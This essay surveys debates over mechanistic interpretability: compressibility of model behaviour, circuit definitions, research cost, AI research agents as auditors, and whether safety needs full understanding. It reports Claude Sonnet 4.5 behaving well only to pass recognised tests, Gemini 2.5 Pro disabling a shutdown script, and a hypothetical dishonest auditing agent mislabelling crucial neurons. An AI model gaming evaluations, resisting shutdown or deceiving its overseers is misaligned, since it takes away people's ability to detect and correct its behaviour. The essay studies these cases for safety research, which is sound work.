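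The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could distil such a model's behaviour into a paragraph, because if that were possible, a far smaller model could probably do the same job. They compare models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule. A summary can describe what a model usually does, but it will leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. *The limited upside of interpretability* similarly argues that an advanced agent's behaviour in its environment may be computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no quicker way to predict it than to run the agent and watch.

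In his 2023 note, Olah hopes that researchers won't have to read a large model one feature at a time. In image models, features come in families, such as detectors for the same shape at different angles, and the circuits that build them follow the same pattern. Language models seem to have neurons for "token X in language Y". One description with blanks for the token and the language could in principle cover 1,000 tokens in 50 languages, or 50,000 neurons. People can understand a large database in the same way, without reading every entry.

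Most of Olah's examples come from image models, and he calls the whole note extremely speculative. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him saying that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a strong case that a paragraph can't reproduce everything a model does, but a weaker one that a short statement can't be true of one part of it. "The assistant favours Halden whenever someone is choosing a coffee machine" is one sentence, however large the assistant is. The weather comparison supports this, since forecasters rely on air pressure, which summarises the motion of countless molecules. The behaviour described in the Halden sentence might still consist of hundreds of separate habits, each with its own exceptions. Olah's answer is that the ideal gas law works until the gas condenses, and predicting where the law fails requires a theory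 of molecules. Circuits could likewise help researchers predict where summaries of a model's behaviour fail.

It is also unclear how complete an explanation has to be. In the online dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant argues that for a large model the figure is around 99% of performance. Suppose that guessing from word frequencies gives a loss of 7, an older model has a loss of 2.1 and a newer one has a loss of 2. An explanation that recovers 98% of the newer model's improvement over guessing has a loss of

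7 − 0.98 × (7 − 2) = 2.1.

The explanation performs no better than the older model, so it might omit everything that only the newer model can do, including whatever makes the newer model dangerous.

Existing explanations fall well short of this, even for single heads. The participants estimate that a program doing only strict induction would recover perhaps 10% to 20% of an induction head's contribution. For a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses copying, the figure is 77% with a loose description and 30% to 40% with a more specific one. The other participant replies that a newer model's advantage may lie in a few crucial places, which an explanation could cover without being 99% complete. Some of the missing performance may also come from the disruption any ablation causes.

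Researchers could test whether a short explanation exists by explaining an assistant's behaviour in 100 conversations, then in 1,000, and counting the new rules they need. If they need few new rules, and the old ones correctly predict the exceptions, Olah's hope would look much more realistic. If the number of rules keeps growing in proportion to the number of conversations, Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right.

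### What counts as one circuit

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field needs philosophers to help clarify its concepts. "Circuit" is a good candidate. When Rai and colleagues searched for sums and boxes together, they found a single subgraph that did both, and researchers have no agreed rule for deciding whether that is one circuit or two. This hardly matters for explaining how a model closes a quotation mark, but it matters a lot for a goal, because the question there is whether one mechanism or many produce the behaviour.

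In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the field's foundations by arguing that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that an explanation's fit to a model is well defined. If they are right, researchers can at least compare two accounts of the Halden assistant. But two accounts may fit equally well, as the work on non-identifiability shows, and a measure of fit doesn't determine where one circuit ends and another begins.

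Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, is less worried about definitions. He concedes that nobody has a precise definition of "full understanding", but notes that AI systems have become much more capable without a precise definition of general intelligence. For the Halden team, it may be enough to find a circuit in gift lists that also accounts for the softened reviews, even if people disagree about what to call it.

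### The cost of finding it

Gao wants to start with small models and understand them rigorously. The name circuit from 2022 consists of whole attention heads, each with 64 channels. In weight-sparse models, he and his colleagues can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He thinks researchers could build an interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, if they design good measures of interpretability and work to improve models' scores on them. Patterns that recur in that model would then help them understand GPT-2.

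The comparison with 2022 favors the new circuits, because they come from models that OpenAI trained to be interpretable. Gao acknowledges this, and also that randomly chosen neurons in those models are much harder to interpret than the ones in the circuits. On the strictest tests that he and his colleagues can think of, every existing method scores zero. He sees this as an advantage, since researchers can measure their progress and have plenty of room to improve.

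Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, doubt that the gap will close soon. Language models now write long chains of reasoning, use tools and work over many turns, which makes their algorithms far more complicated. Self-repair makes causal experiments harder to interpret, SAEs still reconstruct activations with significant error, and models built to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to use at the frontier.

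The team's most persuasive evidence is its own experience with SAEs. It worked on them for much of 2024 and judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. The scores improved, but the researchers couldn't say what a smaller error would allow anyone to do. They learned more from using SAEs. For example, they had predicted that a probe built from a few SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but the prediction was largely wrong.

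Hendrycks and Hiscott list earlier disappointments. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a decision, barely changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. A neuron in BERT, an early language model, had a clear meaning on one dataset and a different one on another. The Chinchilla study took months of intensive work and produced only a partial explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

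That verdict is harder to defend now. Anthropic has since used natural language autoencoders to find a fault in Opus 4.6's training data, and Nanda's team counts the discovery of implicit planning among the field's real successes. But most of the practical results come from reading or steering activations, with attribution graphs used as a supplement, so the argument from past results still has some force against circuit analysis in particular.

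Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it goes on, like a jigsaw puzzle. Larger models also learn narrower neurons, which he finds easier to recognise, and he reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. He concludes that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter for safety. Someone searching for "deception" may find that no single thing in the model matches the word, but if they have already explained the surrounding neurons, they can see which smaller pieces contribute to deceptive replies.

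This would suit the Halden team, which doesn't know what to look for. But several circuits can account for the same behaviour, whereas a jigsaw has only one solution. A wrong label that happens to fit would also mislead people about its neighbours. Nanda's objection that neurons may matter mainly in combination also applies, because there are vastly more combinations than neurons.

If Gao and Cammarata are right, explaining the hundredth circuit in a model should take much less work than explaining the tenth, and a second model should take less work than the first. Their view would be less plausible if the work per circuit stayed constant, or if researchers had to keep revising their labels when they studied neighbouring neurons.

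### Research agents as the missing labour

AI systems could also reduce the human labour needed by doing the research. In 2023, Olah thought interpretability might have to rely on AI to keep pace with AI. A commenter on Gao's post argues that people should judge today's ambitious methods by where they might lead with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour.

Language models can already do some of this work. Agents have described neurons in a Qwen model, a small language model can annotate an attribution graph for a few cents, and agents using natural language autoencoders have found a planted objective. These results are useful, but each came from a well-defined task with a score or a known answer. They don't show that agents can fully explain how a model pursues a goal nobody planted.

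*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training AI assistants to understand other models. The assistants should be trained on a task they can't do well without learning about a model's internals, such as predicting the model's behaviour from its activations. In one such system, an encoder compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and a separate decoder answers questions using only that list. People can read the list and test many of the answers by experiment. The assistant should also improve with more compute and data. But most of what it learns would stay inside it, so people might get correct answers about one model from another model that they understand no better.

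Checking the agents' work is the harder problem. Suppose agents describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and a person checks 500 of them at random and finds no mistakes. The person can then be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.6%, which still allows for more than 1,800 wrong descriptions.

Tools can also repeat the same kind of mistake. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that appeared to have several unrelated functions. In many cases, it was detecting that the next word would be "boat", but the tool had used only the text before each activation. Someone who checked the results with the same tool would have missed this too.

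These calculations assume an honest agent. Olah asks whether people should trust an AI system to audit the safety of AI systems. A dishonest agent could mislabel only the few neurons that matter, and a random check of 500 neurons would almost certainly miss them. He thinks there are ways to address this problem, but that many of them would make interpretability likely to fail in the same situations as other safety methods. He is more comfortable with AI speeding up the research while people verify the important parts.

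Automated research checked by reviewers could work for claims that people can test, such as "suppressing this feature changes the answer to Sacramento". It would help much less with "this model has no other goals", because no single experiment can confirm that. Developers could measure how reliable the checking is by planting false explanations in the agents' reports and counting how many the reviewers catch. A high detection rate would support automated research, but only for the kinds of error that developers thought to plant.

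### Does safety need it?

Nanda's team thinks partial understanding is often enough. It recommends trying the simplest method first and judging it on a proxy task, a measurable problem that stands in for the real aim. Its main example is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic researchers made a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, which raised the rate to roughly 8%. Despite the work put into them, SAEs did not beat this simple method.

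In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Nanda's team explained this behaviour without needing to look inside the model. They read its written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown did, the model always complied.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also think that making models safe doesn't require understanding their mechanisms. They favour representation engineering, which finds and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons without explaining the circuits behind them. Hendrycks has worked on this method, so he isn't a neutral judge of the alternatives.

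Gao compares such fixes to changing a program's settings at random until it works, without knowing when it will break again. An explanation of why a safety method works would help people predict whether it will still work on very different future models. A commenter adds that using a detector gives models an incentive to hide. If the company retrains the Halden assistant until a probe no longer detects the preference, the training may have removed the preference or only changed it into a form that the probe misses. Tracing the mechanism might show which happened.

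Nanda's team warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark but fail against strategic deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* likewise criticises judging interpretability tools by a chosen downstream score. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks what the pragmatic approach can offer in place of a guarantee that an AI system is honestly reporting its beliefs.

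The best reply comes from a commenter on Gao's post, who argues that no person can take in enough detail to be certain of any answer about a model, because they would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in it that could overturn the answer. If the aim is only a more reliable answer, the commenter doesn't see why anyone would call that aim ambitious. This argument is convincing for claims that something is absent, but the Halden team could show that a preference is present without explaining the whole model.

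Nanda doesn't offer guarantees either. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence, and called probes a boring technique that works. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarised his view as that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. But Nanda's team still calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several, and says attribution graphs should be a standard tool for anyone who already has the transcoders. Much of the team's disagreement with Gao is therefore about what the next researcher should work on.

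An auditing exercise could test whether circuits add anything that safety needs. A developer would plant a goal in a model and then train it until probes and word readouts no longer revealed the goal. One team would search for the goal using only simple methods, and another would also have circuit tools. If the second team found the goal much more often, that would be good evidence for the ambitious side. If the simple methods still worked, Nanda's team would have the better case. If both teams failed, safety might need something better than simple methods, but today's circuit tools would not meet that need.
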